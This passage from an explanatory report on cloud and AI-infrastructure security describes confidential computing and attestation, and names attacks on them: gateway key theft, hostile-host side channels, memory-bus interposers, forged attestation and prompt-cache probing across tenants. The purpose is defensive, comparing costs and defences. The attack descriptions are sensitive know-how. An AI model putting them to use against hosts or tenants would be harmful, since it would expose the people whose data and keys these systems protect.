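| RAGFlow | An unidentified flaw in the application | Changed the program to copy new provider keys as customers entered them |
| Kestra | A flaw that bypassed the login | Read other containers' settings and mined cryptocurrency |

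On the LiteLLM gateway, the intruders first searched the running program's settings for passwords and keys. They used one of these to open the gateway's database and tried to copy the provider details and virtual keys stored there. They also set up a way to log back in, so restarting the gateway would not have removed their access.

Microsoft does not say how many customers lost keys or how often such attacks happen, but there is other evidence that attackers are looking for gateways. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that decoy systems run by the security company Wiz attracted attacks on LiteLLM and attempts to collect credentials from AI systems.

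Hardware isolation does not help here because the intruder takes over a program that already has permission to use the keys. A stolen key also works from another computer, and the provider may see only a customer with valid credentials.

Microsoft recommends updating gateways promptly, keeping their management pages off the public internet and replacing every key after a break-in. It also advises giving each team a virtual key with a spending limit and storing provider keys in a separate, protected system. These measures reduce the damage, but an intruder who controls the gateway may still be able to fetch the provider keys, because the gateway has to fetch them to use them. A spending limit caps the bill, but the clinic's prompts still pass through the gateway in readable form.

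## What changes if the provider itself is not trusted?

The clinic has so far trusted the hypervisor and the provider's staff in its threat model. Suppose it now treats both as possible attackers. The attacker might be a rogue administrator, a tenant who has escaped from a virtual machine, or the provider itself, acting on its own initiative or under a government's orders. Encrypting disks and network traffic is not enough against them, because a program works on unencrypted data in memory, and whoever controls the host can normally read that memory.

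Trusted execution environments are meant to protect that memory even from the machine's operator. The industry calls this approach confidential computing.

### From measurement to key release

Suppose the clinic wants to run its patient database in a protected virtual machine. The provider's hypervisor still starts the machine, because it allocates the memory and cores. As the first software loads, the processor computes a hash of it, called a measurement. Changing a single byte of that software would change the measurement.

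The processor encrypts the virtual machine's data before writing it to memory, using a key that stays inside the processor. The data is readable in the cores and caches, but an administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. The processor also has to stop the host from altering that memory. In AMD's version, SEV-SNP, a table records who owns each page of memory, and the processor enforces that ownership.

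So far, the clinic has no evidence that any of this happened. The provider could have started an ordinary virtual machine with spying software in it. Remote attestation is meant to rule this out. The clinic sends a fresh random number, the virtual machine creates a pair of keys, and the processor signs a report:

report = sign(measurement, firmware version, public key, random number)

The signing key belongs to that one processor, and the manufacturer has certified it. The clinic checks the signature and the certificate, compares the measurement with that of the software it built, and confirms that the random number is the one it just sent. It also checks the firmware version. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* explains that when Intel fixes a flaw in a trusted component, customers can use attestation to confirm that a machine has the fix.

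If everything matches, the clinic encrypts its disk key with the public key in the report and sends it to the virtual machine. Only the virtual machine can decrypt the disk key, which it needs to read the patient records.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of bugs. A malicious booking plug-in would pass every check if it was part of the measured software. The provider can still switch the machine off.

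### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and GPUs

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect an enclave, a private region inside a single program. The rest of the program and the operating system stay outside it, which keeps the amount of trusted software small, but developers usually have to split their program in two. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine instead. Intel says most applications then need no code changes. But the clinic has to trust a complete operating system inside the virtual machine, where one serious bug could expose everything.

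NVIDIA has offered a confidential mode for data-centre GPUs since the H100. It protects data travelling between a confidential virtual machine and the GPU, and blocks the host from accessing the GPU's memory, although data there is not encrypted. Encrypting the traffic takes time and caused most of GIFT-CC's overhead. Newer Intel processors support TDX Connect, which *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6* describes as encrypted communication between a confidential virtual machine and a device such as a GPU.

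| Technology | What it protects | What the host can still observe |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of a program | The enclave's requests to the operating system, which memory pages it uses, and when it runs |
| AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The size and timing of network and disk traffic, which pages the machine uses, and when it runs |
| NVIDIA confidential GPUs | Work on the GPU and the data sent to it | The size and timing of transfers, and how long the GPU is busy |

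Intel announced on 9 October 2026 that its upcoming Diamond Rapids server processors would be the last to include SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel will support existing SGX systems into the early 2030s and focus on TDX. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) reports that Intel attributed the change to how customers use the cloud, and interprets the move as a tacit admission that AMD's approach suited hosting companies better.

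TDX shares most of the weaknesses described below, so moving to it will not by itself remove them. TDX attestation has also relied on a key held in an SGX enclave, so Intel will presumably need to keep that key elsewhere on processors without SGX.

### What a hostile host can do with software

On Cloud Run, a neighbour using Prime+Probe had to get onto the victim's machine, find the right cache set and take measurements despite noise from other tenants. A hostile host can skip most of this. It chose the physical memory that the clinic's virtual machine uses, so it knows far more about which cache sets to watch. It can also move other tenants to different machines and keep the clinic's program on one core.

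The host can also make a page of the program's memory inaccessible and wait for the processor to report a page fault when the program tries to use it. The host then knows exactly which page the program used, without having to measure timing. By repeating this, it can follow the program from page to page.

For finer detail, the host can interrupt the program after every instruction or every few instructions (single-stepping). This lets the host take measurements while the victim is paused, whereas a neighbour has to measure while the victim runs. TDXploit, a 2025 attack cited in *Proof of Cloud* (2025), provides techniques for single-stepping and cache attacks on TDX.

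Another attack, MicroScope, lets a malicious operating system make an SGX enclave repeat a piece of code as often as the attacker likes. Averaging n measurements reduces independent random noise by a factor of √n, so 10,000 repetitions reduce it a hundredfold. Noise can therefore protect a secret that a program uses only once from a neighbouring tenant, but not from an operating system that can repeat the code.

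Constant-time code still helps against these measurements, but not against an attacker who can read the data itself. *SKYFALL*, a transient execution attack on AMD processors, can let a malicious host recover data from an SEV-SNP virtual machine. The processor predicts where an item is in its level 1 cache using a short hash of the item's address. The attacker picks another address with the same hash as the protected data's address, and the processor briefly uses the protected data before checking the full address.

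*Mior* (2026) attacks the protection while the server is starting up, when a small security processor inside an AMD chip has to set up the table of page owners. The processor's reads and writes travel over the chip's internal network, much of which AMD lets motherboard makers configure. Mior reroutes this traffic to a device that the attacker controls, so the processor's checks succeed but the real table never gets set up. The hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports.

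Like *Mior*, the attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) needs no physical access. It extracts the secret seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The attacker first runs their own code on the security processor, then exploits weak access controls on the part of the chip that stores the seed. An update can fix faulty firmware but can't replace the seed, which is built into the chip. Someone who has the seed could produce a report that shows up-to-date firmware on a machine whose firmware is out of date.

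### Attacks on the memory bus

An attacker with physical access can fit an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Everything that passes through it is encrypted, but the encryption on these server processors has a weakness:

ciphertext = E(K, a, p)

Here K is the secret key, a is the physical address, and p is the data. With the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program repeatedly writes patients' test results, either "positive" or "negative", to one address, and nothing else in that block changes. Someone watching the bus sees only two different ciphertexts for that block. If they know one patient's result, they can work out what each ciphertext means and read all the other results.

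Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used this to steal signing keys. A common way to compute a signature processes the secret nonce several bits at a time, using each group to choose an entry from a table. With four-bit groups, for example, the table has 16 entries, and 64 choices cover a 256-bit nonce. The researchers built a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts, watched each chosen entry cross the bus and looked it up to recover the bits. A complete nonce is enough to calculate the private key. Constant-time code doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker recognises the value rather than the pattern of memory use.

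The attack needs host control as well as an interposer. An Intel server must have at least eight memory modules to run TDX or SGX, and the interposer could watch only one of 16 memory channels. The researchers therefore changed the operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel. They also repeatedly cleared the caches to force the processor to fetch the data from memory, and controlled the victim program's progress so that they knew when to record.

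Earlier researchers had estimated that such a set-up would cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on second-hand equipment and needed only tweezers and a simple soldering iron to assemble it.

| Attack | Equipment | Memory type | What the interposer does | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | About $50 | DDR4 | Makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory; also breaks SEV-SNP |
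| WireTap, 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Records encrypted traffic | An Intel attestation key valid for SGX and TDX; signing keys from an SEV-SNP virtual machine |
| DDRop, 2026 | "Low-cost" | DDR5 | Discards selected writes | Forged TDX attestation; interference with SEV-SNP machines |

The prices for Battering RAM and WireTap come from SecurityWeek, including its article *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. According to KU Leuven, the Battering RAM researchers' university, the same team broke AMD's protection in 2024 with BadRAM, and Intel and AMD then released software fixes. Those fixes check for misdirected addresses when the server starts, so Battering RAM evades them by behaving normally at startup and redirecting addresses later.

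DDRop exploits the lack of freshness: the processor can't check whether encrypted data is current. If a memory module discards a write, the old ciphertext stays in memory and decrypts without an error. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used an interposer to make modules discard writes by causing a transmission error and hiding the alert from the processor. On TDX, this let them switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forge its attestation reports. The attack doesn't require a bug in the victim's software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that DDRop, like TEE.fail, requires control of the server as well as the interposer. But the TEE.fail equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, which someone might notice. DDRop uses a compact board that works at full speed and that an attacker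 can install in minutes.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the version of SGX Intel once built into personal computers resisted attacks that rely on repeated ciphertexts, because its encryption changed with every write. That version could protect at most 512 megabytes of memory. On servers, Intel gave up encryption that changes with every write so that SGX could protect up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption of existing processors with an update.

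### "Out of scope" in the provider's own building

Neither Intel nor AMD regards these attacks as a failure of its product. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption offers limited secrecy against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. It did not plan to list the attacks as vulnerabilities. Some newer processors have an optional integrity check that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. However, it does not stop an attacker who only records traffic, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that recording also works on newer processors with DDR5 memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

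Both companies had published these limits before the attacks appeared, so they did not change their promises. The wider industry has been less clear. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, generally counts snooping on the memory bus as a basic physical attack that confidential computing should address, though the degree of protection varies by product.

For the clinic, the threat depends on who at the provider is attacking. A rogue administrator working from another country can control the host but can't fit an interposer. A tenant who escapes from a virtual machine also lacks physical access. A technician in the data centre can fit an interposer but may not have an administrator password. If the provider keeps these jobs separate, guards the building and inspects its servers, an attacker inside the company needs an accomplice. *TEE Anchor* similarly says that closely guarded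 data centres are harder to attack physically.

The provider as a company has both the passwords and physical access to the servers. If its management decides to read the clinic's data, or a court orders it to, it would use the attack that the vendors exclude from their threat models. The clinic's protection then comes from contracts, law and the risk of discovery. Chuang and colleagues similarly advise users to make sure they trust their cloud.

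Guarding the data centre also doesn't fully protect against a stolen attestation key, because an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to sign reports for an unprotected machine. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that this lets someone "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". A rogue administrator with such a key could send the clinic's connection to an ordinary virtual machine that passes attestation, without visiting the data centre.

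Chuang and colleagues also passed off an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own. They then ran a language-model application without any hardware protection, though its users would have seen a successful attestation check.

The clinic can guard against borrowed keys by accepting reports only from processors on an approved list. Intel says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying their certificates during attestation. *TEE Anchor* and *Proof of Cloud* propose related ways for an organisation to vouch for a machine or show that it is in a real data centre. These checks exclude a server at the attacker's home, but someone has to compile the list, usually the provider if the server is rented. The clinic does not have to trust every administrator, but it still has to trust the provider about where the servers are and who can open them.

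### Private Processing on WhatsApp

Meta uses confidential computing in Private Processing, a service announced in 2025 that runs AI features such as message summaries for WhatsApp. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, but summarizing them requires a model too large for most phones. According to Meta, the model runs in confidential virtual machines with confidential GPUs. The phone sends its request through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's network address from Meta. Before sending any messages, the phone checks the server's attestation against a record of approved software that an outside company keeps. The server is meant to keep no messages after it replies.

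The relay makes it harder for Meta to single out one person's requests and send them to a compromised server. It does not hide the length of replies from an eavesdropper, so the service would still need to pad them.

In July 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden reported a flaw in attested TLS, which combines attestation with ordinary web encryption. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a phone can check a genuine server but end up encrypting its data for a malicious one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Private Processing and Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems. The attacker needs a compromised machine to receive the connection, so cheap physical attacks on a single server could affect users of all the others.

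A user of Private Processing still has to trust several parties:

| Who or what | Why the user depends on them |
|---|---|
| The makers of the processors and GPUs | They certify the attestation keys, and a flaw in their chips can expose messages |
| Meta's data-centre staff | The chips' guarantees don't cover someone who fits an interposer |
| The relay company | It could help Meta connect a request with a person |
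| The keeper of the software record, and people who inspect the software | The phone accepts any approved version, including one with an undiscovered bug |
| The WhatsApp app | It sees the messages before encryption and carries out all the checks |

Meta runs the servers and also writes the app. A harmful update could skip attestation or copy messages directly from the phone, and no protection in the data centre would prevent either.

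## Which defences matter at which level?

Customers have to choose among defences because most work against one or two kinds of attacker, and many slow the machine down or add to the customer's bill. For example, attestation doesn't protect against a stolen access key. Replacing the key addresses that threat, but not a technician with an interposer.

Information about how much defences slow systems down is harder to find than information about attacks. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model serving, notes that earlier surveys mostly studied security separately from speed and left the trade-offs between them largely unexamined. Bazm and colleagues compared defences against timing and cache attacks in 2017 and judged that nearly all of them slowed programs significantly. Düppel, one of the defences with lower overhead, adds noise to a core's private caches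 between the two steps of Prime+Probe. It slows programs by at most 7%, but it does not cover the last-level cache.

### The defences compared

| Defence | Attacker | What it removes or reduces | What stays open | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt cache for each customer | Service access | Removes tests for other customers' prompts | Stolen keys, packet sizes, customers who share an account | First token up to 38.9% later |
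| Padding of streamed replies | Eavesdropper on the network | Reduces what packet sizes reveal | Timing, and any later connection without padding | Slightly more data |
| Placement that mixes fewer customers (Double-Dip) | Shared hardware | Reduces the chance of co-location | Attackers with many accounts | 0.39% change in calls that find their function loaded |
| Dedicated host | Shared hardware, shared memory | Removes neighbours | The service's interface, the network, the provider | At least $323 a month instead of $17 in one AWS example |
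| No shared pages between tenants | Shared memory | Removes Flush+Reload between tenants | Prime+Probe | More memory; no general figure |
| Constant-time code | Shared hardware, shared memory | Removes the link between a key and cache use | Attacks that read the key itself | Usually slower; no general figure |
| Noise in private caches (Düppel) | Shared hardware | Reduces what Prime+Probe reveals | The last-level cache | Up to 7% slower |
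| Guest memory kept out of the hypervisor's map | Shared hardware | Removes a route by which the hypervisor can load a guest's data by mistake | The host's own data | "Low"; no figure |
| Error-correcting GPU memory | Shared hardware | Corrects single bit flips | Several flips in one group | Up to 10% slower on an A6000, and about 6% of its memory |
| GPU partitions (MIG) | Shared hardware | Removes sharing of compute units and level 2 cache | Memory barriers, shared counters, the driver | No figure |
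| Separate kernel for each tenant | A tenant attempting an escape | Removes the shared kernel as a way in | Flaws in the hypervisor and the host's network code | No general figure |
| Trusted execution environment | Host control | Removes ordinary access to a program's memory | Page use and timing, interposers, stolen attestation keys | Up to 10.7% of throughput in GIFT-CC, which also separates customers |
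| Protected logins and management systems | Anyone seeking host control | Reduces the chance of a break-in | Software flaws | No figure |

These overheads come from separate experiments, so their sum would be meaningless. "No figure" means the overhead is unknown, not zero.

A reader can use the table by choosing one asset, finding the rows for the attackers who might plausibly want it, and checking what each defence leaves open, because an attacker who fails one way will try another. For example, if the clinic worries about a neighbour on its server, a ban on shared pages leaves Prime+Probe open. Constant-time code closes that route to the encryption key, but not to the rest of the website's data. A dedicated host keeps the neighbour away from both the key and the data, but a visitor can still attack the login page.

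### An attack as a product of chances

A neighbour who wants a signing key has to get onto the victim's machine, find the part of the cache that matters and extract the key:

P(success) = P(co-location) × P(target found) × P(extraction)

Each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. The Cloud Run experiments give rough values. In the us-central1 data centre, Zhao and colleagues reached 61.3% of one victim account's containers. In their later attack on signing code, they found a usable signal in 47 of 52 pairs of containers, or about 90%. Multiplying the two gives about 55%. The last probability is unknown because they recovered parts of nonces but did not calculate a private key.

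A defence that makes any one step of an attack impossible stops the whole attack, however skilled the attacker is. Constant-time code does this by preventing key extraction through cache timing. A defence that only makes a step less likely to succeed is weaker, because the attacker can try again. Suppose extraction always works and a new scheduler cuts the chance of co-location with the victim from 55% to 5.5% per attempt. Over ten independent attempts, the attacker still has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. At about $23 per attempt, the measured cost in us-central1, ten attempts would cost $230.

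Providers have several ways to lower the first factor. *Co-Location-Resistant Clouds* (Azar, Kamara and colleagues, 2014) treats this as a packing problem. Virtual machines arrive one at a time, each with its own needs, and an algorithm has to place them on servers so that attacks between neighbours are harder, without giving each customer a private server.

A provider can also make co-location harder to confirm by hiding the processor counter that revealed a machine's boot time on Cloud Run. According to Zhao and colleagues, current Intel and AMD processors can disguise this counter inside a virtual machine without slowing programs down. For ordinary containers, the kernel would have to handle every read of the counter, which would slow down programs that check the time often. In one case they cite, the Cassandra database's write latency fell by 43% after it switched from a similarly slow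 clock to the processor's counter.

Cloud Run's time limit on requests left an attacker who didn't know the target's position practically no chance of finding it, until Zhao and colleagues sped up the preparation. A defence that depends on the attacker being slow can fail suddenly in this way. Not sharing a machine with other tenants avoids this weakness.

A defence that stops one attack may have no effect on another. Constant-time code protects against timing attacks but not against L1TF Reloaded, which reads the key directly. A dedicated host stops both, because both require the attacker to share a machine with the victim, so it is worth more than a defence that stops only one. Neither defence affects an attacker with a stolen password, who doesn't need to be on the same machine.

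### When repeated attempts are not independent

With a 40% chance per attempt, as measured on EC2 in 2009, five independent attempts succeed with probability

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

or about 92%. But attempts in a real cloud may not be independent. Because of Cloud Run's preferred hosts, the 800 containers that Zhao and colleagues launched six times, 45 minutes apart, landed on nearly the same machines every time, even with a different service for each launch. Suppose an attacker's preferred hosts include the victim's in 40% of cases. The first attempt then succeeds 40% of the time, and the next four add almost nothing. The attacker has to change something, for example by using another account or creating heavy demand.

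A milder version of this occurred on EC2 in 2009. Researchers started 40 victim instances, which landed on 36 physical machines, and launched 20 attacker instances every hour for about two days. They reached 24 of the 36 machines, or 67%. If each round had even an independent 10% chance of reaching each machine, 30 rounds would have reached about 96% of them.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who has found a victim once can record which hosts it used and look for those hosts next time. On Cloud Run, about 90% of the boot-time fingerprints were still valid after two days. An attacker can also accumulate partial nonces across attempts. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 92%. A defender learns more by asking how an attacker could make an independent attempt, and what resources that would take, than by counting launches.

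### A clinic that uses a hosted language model

The clinic drafts its letters with a software company's tool, which sends them to an AI company's model. The clinic's main assets are the pat details in prompts and replies, and the access key that lets it use the tool. The plausible attackers are other customers of the same tool, someone who steals an access key, and an eavesdropper on the clinic's network. Another tenant measuring timing on the shared GPU is less of a concern, because the model's customers can't run code on it.

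The clinic should first ask the software company to send a separate isolation key for each clinic, so that the AI company doesn't reuse one clinic's prompts for another. Second, it should limit what each access key can do, be ready to replace keys quickly, and ask how the software company protects its own keys. Third, it should receive each letter whole instead of streamed; the only drawback is a short wait.

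Paying extra for confidential GPUs would not help against any of these attackers, because the serving program would still reuse stored prompts inside the protected area, accept a stolen key and send packets of the same size. Confidential GPUs become useful only if the clinic also distrusts the AI company or its host.

A larger institution can run the model on its own hardware. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a hospital server with eight A100 GPUs and up to three network zones. The entry zone accepts traffic only from the hospital's own network. The chat program and vLLM run in an inner zone with no route to the outside, which makes it harder for an intruder there to send data out. An optional third zone allows limited connections such as login checks. Running the model on-premise removes the AI company and its other customers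 from the threat model, but the zones do not separate two departments' prompts inside vLLM.

### A firm that signs software in serverless functions

Here, the asset is the private key used to sign the firm's updates. Anyone who stole it could pass off malicious software as the firm's own. A neighbouring tenant might extract the key with Prime+Probe or L1TF Reloaded, but an intruder with a stolen cloud login may not need the key, because they can use the function to sign a malicious file.

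The first defence is therefore to control who can request signatures. This also hinders the neighbour, because the attacker on Cloud Run triggered the signatures it recorded. The second is an up-to-date, constant-time signing library, which costs the firm little. The third is to move only the signing step to a dedicated host with a processor that L1TF does not affect, and leave everything else serverless. Even at a few hundred dollars a month, that host would cost much less than a malicious update.

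Renting larger containers would waste money. Zhao and colleagues tried victim containers from a quarter of a core with 256 megabytes of memory to four cores with 4 gigabytes, and in most cases found no significant difference in how many their attack reached. A larger size can help on EC2, because a large enough virtual machine has the last-level cache to itself. The firm therefore needs to know which hardware a larger size reserves for it.

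### An AI developer with valuable weights on rented GPUs

A model's size can protect it from slow leaks. The compressed weights of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, take up about 465 gigabytes. Copying them at L1TF Reloaded's speed of one byte per second would take about 14,700 years, compared with about an hour over a network connection of one gigabit per second. An intruder with access to the files is therefore a greater threat to the developer than a slow leak. But if the developer encrypts the files with a 32-byte key, an attacker who knew where to look could read the key in about half a minute at L1TF Reloaded's speed.

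The plausible attackers are an intruder in the developer's or provider's management systems, a tenant who gets through a badly configured network, a rogue administrator, and a competitor who sends the model many prompts and trains a copy on its responses. The developer should first rent whole servers and ask for evidence that the provider has isolated the GPU network, closed the management network to tenants and put the network cards in zero-trust mode. Second, it should restrict who can read the stored weights and limit outgoing traffic. At ten megabits per second, copying 465 gigabytes takes more than four days, which allows time to detect the transfer. Third, it should encrypt the weights and release the key only to a confidential virtual machine and GPU that pass attestation.

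Giving each customer a separate copy of the model would increase the risk of the weights being stolen, because more machines would hold them. *Securing the Agent* (2026), a design for business software that shares one model among tenants, calls separate copies costly and impractical at scale.

None of these defences stops the competitor.

### Layered isolation in a company's own cluster

Companies that move AI work onto their own machines still have tenants, who are now their own employees. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, describe a shared GPU cluster at Pegatron, a company in Taiwan, that ran GLM models for coding agents. They point out that code and prompts from several departments end up in the same GPU memory and host logs.

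Pegatron uses three layers of isolation:

| Layer | What Pegatron uses | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | MIG partitions, but not on the GPUs that serve the large model | Sharing of compute units and GPU memory between other jobs |
| Network and containers | Separate Kubernetes namespaces, strict network rules, encrypted connections that identify both ends | Which programs can reach each other |
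| Requests | A token for each developer, with permissions that depend on the developer's role | Who can use which service |

The cluster also reuses stored prompts, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this reuse can cross requests. They say the three layers enforce the separation between tenants, but none of them blocks an attack on a shared prompt cache. Such an attack requires only service access to the same model, which every developer with a valid token has. The MIG partitions don't cover the GPUs in question, and the network rules let the request through. Unless Pegatron also adds a salt for each department, a developer could test whether someone in another department had recently sent a particular piece of text.

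Using a salt to give each developer a separate cache might reduce cache hits only slightly here. The server found 778 million of 900 million prompt tokens (86.4%) in its cache. Coding agents resend their growing history with every request, so most of those hits probably came from a developer's own earlier requests and would still occur with separate caches. Peng and colleagues did not measure this.

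Costs were measured for one developer over two 28-day periods. Using Anthropic's Claude through its online service cost $9,774, including the developer's time spent fixing defects. Running GLM on a share of Pegatron's GPUs cost $5,859, or 40.1% less. Reserving the same four GPUs around the clock would have cost $14,051, which is 43.8% more than Claude and 2.4 times as much as sharing.

The reserved price indicates what one person would pay to use those GPUs without other tenants. A department could split that cost among its members and would then need protection only from other departments. Sharing saved money, but 74.9% of the developer's code changes with GLM were fixes, compared with 45.9% with Claude. The figures are a rough guide for other companies because the developer was the study's first author, the two periods involved different work, and the labour costs assume 15 minutes per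 fix.

### Where ranking by level misleads

The table treats each attack separately, but flaws that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. For L1TF Reloaded, Hertogh and colleagues combined two weaknesses that earlier fixes had left open because each seemed to pose little risk by itself. Other researchers had already described the combination for another hypervisor, Xen, and one had demonstrated it on Linux after adding a suitable piece of code. In 2025, Hertogh and colleagues made it work on unmodified commercial clouds.

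Analysts can catch some of these combinations by checking a threat model repeatedly. They list the attacker's capabilities, add whatever each known leftover provides, and go through all the attacks again with the longer list, until a pass adds nothing. For L1TF, the second pass would have included an attacker who could choose what the hypervisor loaded. This method can't find a leftover that nobody wrote down, which is one reason to prefer defences that don't depend on such a list, such as removing guest memory from the hypervisor's map.

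Trust boundaries can also be finer than an account. Pegatron's departments share a company, the clinics share a software vendor's account, and a malicious booking plug-in shares the clinic's own virtual machine. Separating accounts doesn't help in any of these cases. Documents that a model searches before it answers can have the same problem. *Securing the Agent* proposes labelling each document with its owner when it enters the system, copying the label to every fragment, and filtering by owner during the search. If the system filtered only afterwards, other tenants' documents could crowd the right ones out of the results. But if the label names only the hospital and not the department, departments can still find each other's files.

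The largest risk in ranking attackers by level is that it draws attention to elegant attacks, because levels describe what attackers can reach, not how often they appear. The SemiAnalysis testers needed only an afternoon to build an attack from outdated software and bad settings, and most of the AI platforms that explained their break-ins in October 2026 blamed stolen credentials or other failures outside the barrier between tenants. Someone who started with the most impressive research might buy confidential computing before closing an exposed management page.

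Focusing on neighbours can also mislead about availability. In simulations with Kumo, Shao and colleagues found that once servers were overloaded, the choice of scheduler affected denial of service much less than it affected co-location. Denial of service then depended mainly on how long each request took, how the system queued requests and how much capacity it had. A clinic that wants its website to stay up may gain more from spare capacity than from a better scheduler.

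Customers can correct for this by estimating the time, money and skill that each attack on an asset would take, and first blocking the attacks that require the least. They will have to repeat this because those requirements change, and AI tools that find old bugs quickly may lower some of them.
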